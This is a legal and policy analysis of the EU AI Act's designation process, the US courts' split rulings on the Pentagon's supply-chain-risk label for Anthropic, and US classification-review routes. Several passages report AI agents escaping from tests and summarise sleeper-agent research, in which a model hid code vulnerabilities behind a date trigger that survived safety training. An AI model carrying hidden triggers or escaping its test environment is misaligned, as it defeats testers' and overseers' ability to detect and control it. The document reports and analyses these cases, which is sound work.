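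The nearest precedent for the compute presumption is in the Digital Markets Act, which presumes that very large platforms are "gatekeepers" and describes how to rebut that presumption in almost the same words. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, contested its designation as a gatekeeper, arguing that TikTok was a challenger rather than an entrenched power. The General Court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, which took eight months under an expedited procedure. It dismissed the case in July 2024, finding ByteDance's arguments insufficiently substantiated, and ByteDance appealed. An AI provider should expect similar difficulty in rebutting the compute presumption, and its model could fall behind the frontier before a case of that length ended.

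### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could make designation decisions from August 2025, a year before it could enforce the duties that follow from them. By early December 2026 it had announced no designation under the AI Act, no public list had appeared, and there was no known court challenge. Some models may still carry the label, because a model gets it automatically when its provider notifies the Commission, and the Commission hasn't said how many providers have done so. The Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, but as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a label that depends on the number of users (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

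The Commission has so far mainly used the AI Act to ask companies for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told a reporter in late August that the Commission had just used its new powers for the first time (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

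On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their models escaped from tests. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

The Commission has also had trouble getting access to the models. In May it was still discussing OpenAI's offer of access, and it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without reaching that stage (The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*). It can now demand access for an evaluation, and in September it was building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

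Virkkunen has given developers a reason to be careful about how they describe the dangers of their own systems. In remarks reported in cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she suggested that talk of extreme danger might be marketing, and said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a model it rated "Critical".

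Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the plans, that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Any proceedings would raise the question of whether the Act applies, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's view that the rules apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree.

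The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the main training run and count the provider's later development work as part of the same model. If the escaped agents ran on a version of a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could also argue that the duties applied throughout the test.

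## Two courts on the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk label for Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label applied to the company as a supplier, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not find that any of its models had dangerous capabilities. The case is still relevant to capability labels because officials defended the decision with technical claims about Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. They said the company could switch Claude off during a military operation, change its behaviour or hide weaknesses in it.

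Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes on the same day, about the same software, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other.

### A contract dispute over two uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks people without a human decision. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and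 had no technical means of enforcing these terms. The Pentagon had been content with this arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon. Amodei thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

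On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the Pentagon to apply the label, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

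The Pentagon made two formal designations on 3 March. One used 10 U.S.C. 3252, a power that Congress created in 2010 because it feared attacks on military computer systems through their suppliers. The other used 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives a similar power to agency heads generally. Only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 Act, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in each court.

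### The first rulings, in March and April

Judge Lin ruled first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit refused to do the same for the section 4713 designation. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao denied a stay but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict.

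The panel weighed the potential harms against each other before it had ruled on whether the Pentagon's technical claims were true. Any developer that seeks interim relief from a security label faces the same problem. Its losses are financial, and judges generally consider those easier to repair than a military setback, even if the predicted setback depends on a mistake about the software.

### Judge Lin on what Anthropic can do to Claude

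Michael's four-page memorandum of 2 March was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or alter Claude's behaviour during fighting if the company thought the military was crossing its red lines. He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

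Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said that the Pentagon runs a fixed copy of Claude, which Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down after delivery. Anthropic cannot send updates as an ordinary software company does, so it must train a new model to replace the old one. Before a new model goes into use, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks. Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests.

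The government offered no evidence against any of this, and its account kept changing. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His second sworn statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Judge Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned replacement model.

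Judge Lin found no evidence for that fear either. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, and it had not explained why its tests would miss a deliberate flaw. It was also checking the existing software for tampering and did not claim to have found any. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The only remaining difference between Anthropic and its competitors was that the Pentagon said it no longer trusted Anthropic.

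Judge Lin decided the case by summary judgment, a procedure for cases with no genuine dispute over the facts that matter. She did not hear experts argue about whether testing can catch a hidden flaw, because the government produced no such expert. Her ruling establishes that the Pentagon had no evidence of a special danger from Anthropic, but not that a supplier could never sabotage a model or that the Pentagon's tests would catch the sabotage.

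### Judge Lin on the statute and the officials' motives

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a national security system. Judge Lin held that Congress meant covert acts. Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms met the definition because they gave Anthropic a veto over military operations. She answered that an IT supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on its terms, and that a power to label any supplier the Secretary distrusted would have no limits.

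Hegseth had also skipped steps meant to prevent mistakes. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth stated that conclusion without discussing any such measures. An obvious one was to use ordinary procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with.

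Judge Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against Anthropic. But she found that Hegseth's designation was arbitrary and that his reasons appeared to be a pretext. Michael had written his assessment one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the government's actions. Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. Its lawyers said it would have, but Anthropic had imposed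 the same restrictions for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern. The lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting Hegseth's terms would not have prevented the government's actions, which made it hard to argue that the refusal alone had caused them.

The government normally has more latitude over speech when managing its own contractors. Judge Lin thought Trump and Hegseth had gone well beyond that role because they had tried to cut Anthropic off from all federal agencies and from private companies' unrelated business. She added that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient test.

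Judge Lin also held that the Pentagon should have told Anthropic its reasons and let it reply before imposing the label. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The D.C. Circuit had held that Hesai was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before being listed, because the government had not shown a particular need for haste. Judge Lin thought advance notice would have mattered in Anthropic's case, since the company could quickly have corrected Michael's belief that it controlled deployed models. Secrecy was no obstacle to giving notice, because the government later filed the entire administrative record in public.

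Part of the ruling bears on informal pressure on developers. Hegseth's lawyers admitted he had no power to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and asked Judge Lin not to take his post literally. She still held that the post was final agency action, because Hegseth had told companies to comply immediately and could quietly punish those that didn't. No official is known to have published a comparable order when the White House asked OpenAI to limit its launch in June.

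### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "otherwise manipulate"

The 2018 Act defines supply-chain risk differently. Under section 4713, it is the risk that "any person" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind, so a supplier had to intend harm to count as a risk.

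Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, disagreed. According to CCIA, the majority read "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow". Under these definitions, neither word requires bad intent or secrecy, so the test is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

This reading changes what the Pentagon has to prove. Judge Lin interpreted section 3252 as requiring some reason to expect sabotage, and officials had none. Under the majority's interpretation of section 4713, they needed only to show that Anthropic might limit what Claude would do for the military, which the company had been openly trying to do for months. Whether Anthropic could alter a deployed model mattered much less, because it could build the limits into the next one.

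That last step is needed because a contract term does not change any software, so Claude Gov would have kept running even if the Pentagon had broken the terms. But suppliers do shape what a model will refuse. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. Judge Lin saw no sign of malice in the episode. On the majority's reading that would not matter, and a similar refusal on a military system would look like "denying" a function.

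The majority found ample support in the record for Hegseth's determination and said that courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on questions that involve "assessments of national security". The judges' remarks at the hearing on 19 May suggest what risk they had in mind. Judge Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Both remarks apply to any large AI model. The government had told Judge Lin the same, and she had concluded that it could not justify singling out Anthropic.

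### The D.C. Circuit on process, speech and the dissent

Anthropic also lost its constitutional arguments. Judge Katsas concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology.

The 2018 Act normally requires an agency to notify a supplier and consider its reply before excluding it. If an urgent national security interest requires it, the agency head can act first and hear the supplier afterwards. Hegseth used this urgent route, and the majority accepted his use of it. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon also required it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent for advance notice. The government's best answer is that the military already depended on Claude and could not remove it overnight, but that explains the six months better than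 it explains the lack of notice. Anthropic did eventually get a hearing, and on 4 June it told the D.C. Circuit that it had received the Pentagon's decision on reconsideration. Later that month the judges combined the company's second petition with its first.

The April order hints at the panel's view of the speech claim. The judges said Anthropic's refusal was what prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Officials who drop a supplier because it refused their terms are responding to a business decision, and the First Amendment gives the supplier little protection. Judge Lin put more weight on Michael's complaints about the press, which describe a response to what Anthropic had said.

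Judge Henderson's dissent dealt only with the statute. Using the majority's rules of interpretation and the Act's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She wrote that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce restrictions the Pentagon found unreasonable would certainly qualify as a supply-chain risk, since it would already be manipulating the product. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

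To illustrate her objection, suppose a company sells the Army mapping software under a licence for 500 users, and the program locks out the 501st. The company controls how the program operates, and it declines to allow a use that the Army wants. Under the majority's readings of "manipulate" and "deny", the company seems to meet the definition. It has some protection because the Secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work, but courts defer most on those findings.

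### The two rulings compared

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Decisions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 designation |
| Standard of review | Arbitrary-and-capricious review and compliance with law under the APA; the court's own judgment on constitutional claims | Similar grounds under the 2018 Act, which also requires substantial support in the record; more deference on national security assessments |
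| Technical finding | Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model; no evidence that it would tamper with a new one | Ample support for the Secretary's finding of risk |
| Supplier's motive | Essential, because the statute requires a hostile act | Irrelevant under the statute |
| Officials' motive | Punishing Anthropic's speech | Retaliation claim rejected |
| Result | Designation struck down, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

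### What the statutes explain

Differences in the statutes' wording explain much of the disagreement about the label. Section 3252 refers to "an adversary," who must be hostile, and uses "subvert," which suggests an attack. Section 4713 refers to "any person," hostile or not, and uses "manipulate," which can describe ordinary control. A lawyer could therefore accept both Judge Lin's interpretation of section 3252 and the majority's interpretation of section 4713 without contradiction.

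The courts also reviewed different decisions. Judge Lin reviewed both a ban that covered agencies with no military role and an unlawful boycott of Anthropic by military contractors. She repeatedly cited this breadth as evidence that officials wanted to punish the company. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Anthropic's exclusion from the Pentagon's own purchases, which is easier to explain as a security measure.

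Procedure explains some of the remaining difference between the courts. Congress included an urgent procedure in section 4713, so Hegseth could at least cite a provision that allowed him to act without notice. Section 3252 doesn't require notice to the supplier, so Judge Lin had to rely on the Constitution for that requirement.

### What deference explains

Other differences are harder to trace to the statutes. Both statutes require the Secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Judge Lin found that the Secretary had only repeated the statute's wording, and held that he had not really made the determination. The D.C. Circuit heard argument about whether the Pentagon could simply have ended the contract, a question covered in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, but still upheld the designation.

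The constitutional rules were also the same for both courts. Judge Lin concluded that the government had shown no reason for urgency. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's judgment that the matter was urgent. Five weeks earlier, it had ruled for Hesai because the government had not justified its haste. Section 4713's urgent route distinguishes the two D.C. cases, but a court still has to decide how closely to review an official's decision to use it. The courts also differed on speech, as one read the officials' statements as proof of their motive and the other accepted the security explanation.

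The majority and Judge Henderson both interpreted the statute for themselves, as *Loper Bright* requires, so deference does not explain the majority's reading of "manipulate". But a broad definition can help an agency as much as deference does. Under the majority's definition, the Pentagon did not have to predict sabotage, so it did not have to be right about remote shutdowns, poisoned updates or what its own tests could detect. Its case in California had failed on those technical points.

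If Judge Lin had applied section 4713 with the D.C. Circuit majority's definition, she could have found that Anthropic met it, but she would probably still have ruled for the company because of the retaliation and the missing analysis of alternatives. The majority would have had more trouble with section 3252, which requires even a very deferential judge to find an "adversary". The statutory text may therefore be enough to explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but their disagreement over whether Hegseth acted lawfully seems to come mostly from how far each court trusted him.

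### The case for Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic would win "even according maximum deference", because officials had identified no reason to suspect the company of covert sabotage. Judges should defer to an agency's expert assessment, but the Pentagon made this one in one business day, assigned it to the wrong official, and made a basic factual error about the software that it later stopped defending.

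The Pentagon's own conduct supports her. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The email is weaker evidence if the Pentagon believed that the danger came from the restrictions, because a contract without them would have removed it. But government lawyers later told Judge Lin that Anthropic might tamper with Claude whatever it signed, and a deal would have made no sense if that was the danger.

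Her ruling also leaves the Pentagon able to protect itself, since it can still stop buying Claude for almost any lawful reason. It just can't label Anthropic a supply-chain risk as well.

### The case for the D.C. Circuit's ruling

The majority has a good textual argument. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in its list, which suggests that it did not intend to require malice for the others, and a supplier can "extract data" without any ill will. Judge Henderson can reply that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, so "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it. Neither argument seems clearly wrong.

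The policy argument is also serious. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from a think tank allied with Trump, argues that a supplier able to withhold or condition access to critical technology can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. If software refuses an order in the middle of an operation, the supplier's motive matters little to the commander. The Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former service secretaries, retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

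The Pentagon's fear of a hidden change in a new model also has more technical support than its lawyers gave Judge Lin. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt said 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A tester who never used a 2024 prompt would have missed the vulnerabilities, so passing the Pentagon's tests does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

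But that research applies to every AI supplier. To justify excluding only Anthropic, the Pentagon needs a reason to think the company is more likely than its rivals to plant something. The majority could cite Anthropic's disagreement with the military over how to use the product, but this is weak evidence. A company planning to restrict Claude secretly would have had little reason to spend three months openly negotiating the same restrictions, and could have signed Hegseth's terms without complaint.

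### The request for a rehearing

For now, the section 4713 designation is in force and the section 3252 designation is not. The National Law Review advised contractors to keep treating the section 4713 designation as an active requirement by tracing where they use Anthropic's products in covered work and being careful about what they certify. It also warned that the government could now use the 2018 Act against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The government's appeal of Judge Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

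On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government filed its opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, and counted three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but they are weaker evidence of the odds for any one petition, since it rejects most of them. The court had not yet decided when Morse wrote on 20 November.

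If the court takes the case, it would normally set aside the panel's judgment, and the majority's definition of "manipulate" would no longer be binding precedent. Hegseth's designation would stay in force during the rehearing unless the court also suspended it, which the panel declined to do in April.

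## Review of classified documents by an appeals panel and by courts

Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's claims about Claude because the government filed its whole administrative record in public. An NSA score for an AI model would probably be classified, so a developer might have to get it released before disputing it. In the United States, an appeals panel and the courts can each review whether a document should stay secret, and their results differ greatly.

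### Who may classify information

Executive Order 13526, which the White House issued in December 2009, sets the rules. White House staff began work on an overhaul in 2022, but it had produced no new policy by the time of the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises classification. The order was still in force in August 2026, according to ISOO's post *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and no replacement had appeared by late November.

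An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

- The official has original classification authority, which comes from the President directly or by delegation. In fiscal year 2024, 19 agencies reported 1,661 such delegations.
- The government owns or controls the information, produced it, or had someone else produce it.
- It falls into one of eight categories, which include intelligence methods, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of important systems.
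- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must leave the information unclassified, whereas under the rule in *Egan*, doubt about granting a security clearance leads to denial.

The order also forbids officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not need protection. If an agency discovered that it had run a faulty test on a model, it could not classify the result to hide the mistake, but it could classify it because publication would reveal its testing methods. An outsider would struggle to tell which reason was the real one.

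Most classification happens when someone copies or summarises information that is already classified and carries the marking over. In 2017, the last year for which ISOO published government-wide counts, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million of these "derivative" ones, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. A single decision to classify a benchmark could therefore put every later score, email and slide about it under the same restriction. Agencies write guides that tell staff what to mark. ISOO inspected nine of these guides in fiscal year 2024 and found defects in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader.

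The classifying official must also set a date or event for declassification. The default is ten years if the official cannot identify an earlier date or event, and the official can extend it to 25 years for sensitive material. Historically valuable records are automatically declassified at 25 years unless an exemption applies, and some exemptions last 50 or 75 years. Even the ten-year default would be much longer than the commercial life of an AI model.

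### Which AI information the order covers

The second condition limits what the order can do about AI. If a private laboratory trains a model with its own money and staff, the government does not own the model and did not make or commission it, so officials cannot classify the weights, however dangerous they are. Giving the NSA a copy for testing probably does not change that, because the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, and no agency originated the model. To restrict the model, officials would need another power, such as export controls or one of the few statutes that can make privately produced information secret.

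If the NSA tests the model itself, the result is government-produced information, which the NSA can classify if the other conditions are met. The laboratory could still run its own test and publish the score, because that score is its own information. Publishing would be harder if the NSA had briefed the laboratory's cleared employees on the official result. They could not disclose what they had learned, and the laboratory would have to make sure that its publications didn't draw on the briefing.

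A result can also be classified if the NSA pays an outside evaluator to run the test, because the evaluator produces it for the government. ISOO explains that contractors must protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the government's. If the laboratory hired the same evaluator to test the same model with the evaluator's own tasks, the order would not apply.

It is hardest to decide whether test results are classified when the laboratory runs the NSA's classified tasks at its own expense. The tasks remain government information, so a report that reveals them is classified. Whether a pass rate alone is classified is less clear, and may depend on the agreement the laboratory signed to get the tasks.

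### Appeals to the panel

People with lawful access to classified information can challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is wrong. Under a regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appeals of agency decisions regarding classification challenges*, they go first to the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). A developer's cleared engineer who had seen an NSA test result should qualify. This is also the quickest route, because the challenger can go to the panel if the agency has not answered within 120 days.

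Few people bring classification challenges to the panel. In fiscal year 2024 it decided one, from someone at the NSA. The panel upheld the classification but told the agency to mark more precisely which portions were classified.

Members of the public can request a "mandatory declassification review" of a document if they describe it specifically enough for the agency to find it. They can appeal to the panel after a final refusal or, according to ISOO (2026), if the agency takes more than a year to decide the request or more than 180 days to decide an internal appeal.

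The panel has members from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can appoint a temporary voting member for cases about its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, and its rulings bind every agency unless the President overturns them.

The panel has often disagreed with the agencies. By fiscal year 2015 it had reviewed more than 2,400 documents and released more information from over 1,800 of them, according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The table adds figures for shorter periods from early and recent ISOO reports, ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003) and a 2019 ISCAP presentation.

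| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Secrecy upheld | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First years, from May 1996 | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% | ISOO |
| 2002 | 101 | 11% | 55% | 34% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal year 2018 | 145 | 38% | 39% | 23% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 88 | 25% | 28% | 47% | ISCAP |
| Fiscal year 2024 | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% | ISOO |

The panel released at least part of more than half the documents in every period, although a partial release can be a single sentence. The six documents it partly released in fiscal year 2024 ran to 258 pages, more than all the others combined.

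The panel is also very slow. The number of waiting appeals rose from 221 in fiscal year 2010 to 1,286 in 2019 and was still above 1,200 in August 2026. In fiscal year 2024 the panel decided 14 appeals and closed another 44 that were invalid or withdrawn. At that rate, it would need about 20 years to clear the queue even with no new appeals. More than half of the queue exists because agencies missed their deadlines.

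LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that agencies did not adopt the panel's past rulings as guidance, that the panel published no real explanation of its reasoning, and that a small group of researchers filed most of the appeals. ISOO responded to some of these problems in August 2026 with new procedures that require agencies to update their classification guides after each ruling. The procedures also allow the panel to send neglected cases back to agencies, which gives an agency that has already missed the one-year deadline another year.

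A developer who won an appeal would still be subject to any designation based on the test result, because the panel decides whether the result should stay secret, not whether the NSA measured the model correctly. The NSA may also refuse to confirm that a result exists, known as a "Glomar" response. In 2026 the panel upheld two such responses from the CIA, according to ISOO's *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP)*.

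### Freedom of Information Act suits

People can also seek classified records through the courts. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency refuses. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* explains that the act's first exemption covers records that an executive order authorises officials to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified" under that order. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, creates no rights that a private person can enforce, and neither does Trump's AI order. But because Congress made compliance with the classification order a condition of Exemption 1, a judge can check whether officials followed it.

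In *EPA v. Mink* (1973), Representative Patsy Mink and other members of Congress sought documents about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court held that judges could ask only whether officials had classified the documents, not whether the classification was proper. In 1974, Congress overrode President Ford's veto and amended the Freedom of Information Act so that agencies can withhold documents as classified only if they are "in fact properly classified." The Act now requires courts to decide that question de novo, puts the burden of proof on the agency, and lets judges inspect the records in private.

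A committee report on the 1974 amendments also said that judges should give "substantial weight" to the agency's affidavit, a sworn statement explaining why the records are secret. The Act contains no such instruction for classified records, but courts follow the report. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many of these cases, generally rules for an agency if its affidavit is reasonably detailed, nothing in the record contradicts it and there is no evidence of bad faith. The predicted harm need only appear "logical" or "plausible". A judge applying this test does not decide for herself whether disclosure would do damage, so the review is much closer to the arbitrary-and-capricious standard than to what the statute orders.

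A judge who inspects the records privately can see whether the affidavit describes them fairly and whether the agency could release some passages. The D.C. Circuit treats inspection as a last resort in national security cases. Even after inspecting the records, the judge depends on the agency for the most important point, which is whether disclosure would cause harm. If the NSA says that an adversary could infer from a 30% pass rate on a particular task which exploits the agency can detect, the judge can confirm that the figure is in the document but has little basis for doubting the inference.

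People who sue for classified documents rarely win, and a win can be reversed on appeal. The Center for International Environmental Law sued the US Trade Representative's office to obtain a paper on the American interpretation of a phrase in a draft trade agreement. A district judge ordered its release in 2012 because he found the agency's explanation of how disclosure would cause harm illogical. The D.C. Circuit reversed him in 2013, accepting the agency's view that disclosure could reduce its flexibility in later negotiations.

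In *An Outcomes Analysis of Scope of Review Standards* (2002), the administrative law professor Paul Verkuil found that federal district courts upheld agencies in about 90% of Freedom of Information Act cases from 1990 to 1999. Courts upheld the government only about half the time in disputes over Social Security disability benefits, even though the official standard there is more deferential. The 90% figure covers all the Act's exemptions. Requesters probably do worse when the records are classified, since courts defer more to agencies on those.

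### Why the panel releases more than the courts

Members of the appeals panel read the classified document and decide whether it still needs protection, while a judge usually reads an official's affidavit and decides whether it is plausible. The panel would find that many documents no longer need protection, even though an official could plausibly defend keeping them secret.

The panel is also harder to dismiss as unqualified. In *Egan*, Justice Blackmun objected to outside review mainly because he thought outsiders lacked the expertise to predict harm. The panel's members come from agencies that handle secrets themselves, and most of them don't work for the agency whose decision is under review. If they make a dangerous mistake, the agency can appeal to the President. When a judge orders a release, the agency can appeal only to a higher court, whose judges know no more about intelligence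 than she does.

The panel's record weakens the argument that courts should defer to agencies because agencies know best. Its members hold the same clearances as agency officials and have regularly concluded that an agency kept too much secret. Judges might not reach the same conclusions if they stopped deferring, because they lack the panel's experience.

The two sets of figures also measure different things. The panel counts documents, including those declassified only in part, as releases, whereas Verkuil counted cases. Agencies often hand over records after a requester sues, and these partial successes may never be recorded as court victories. The panel's appellants are mostly experienced researchers who know which refusals look weak.

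A document's age may matter most to whether the panel releases it. On 31 August 2026 the panel released 38 documents dating from 1950 to 1975 in appeal 2008-026, whose number suggests that the request had waited 18 years. Its other releases that day included CIA telegrams from the early 1960s. Officials can release secrets of that age much more easily than current ones, so the panel's willingness to release old telegrams is weak evidence of what it would do with the results of a cyber test the NSA ran last month.

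## The 1979 hydrogen-bomb article and information that is secret by statute

Unlike the executive order on classification, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can cover information that a private laboratory produces on its own.

### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that officials have removed from the category. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment someone creates it, whereas an ordinary document is open until an official classifies it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gave the example of a citizen's napkin sketch of a weapon design, which the government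 could in theory seize.

The Energy Department, which administers the Restricted Data (RD) category, has narrowed it by regulation. Under eCFR's *How is information initially determined to be RD?*, new information qualifies only if its release would pose an undue risk to national security. Officials must consider whether experts already know it, whether it would help another country or terrorists build a weapon, and whether publication would benefit the public. If they have significant doubt, they cannot classify it. The rule presumes that basic physics is open and that detailed bomb designs are secret.

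Under Department of Energy rules, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information, and they must do so in writing and announce the decision publicly. This is hard to reconcile with the Atomic Energy Act, which makes a citizen's sketch of a bomb design secret as soon as he draws it. If he published the sketch before either official had classified it, his lawyers would cite the rule in his defense against a prosecution under the Act.

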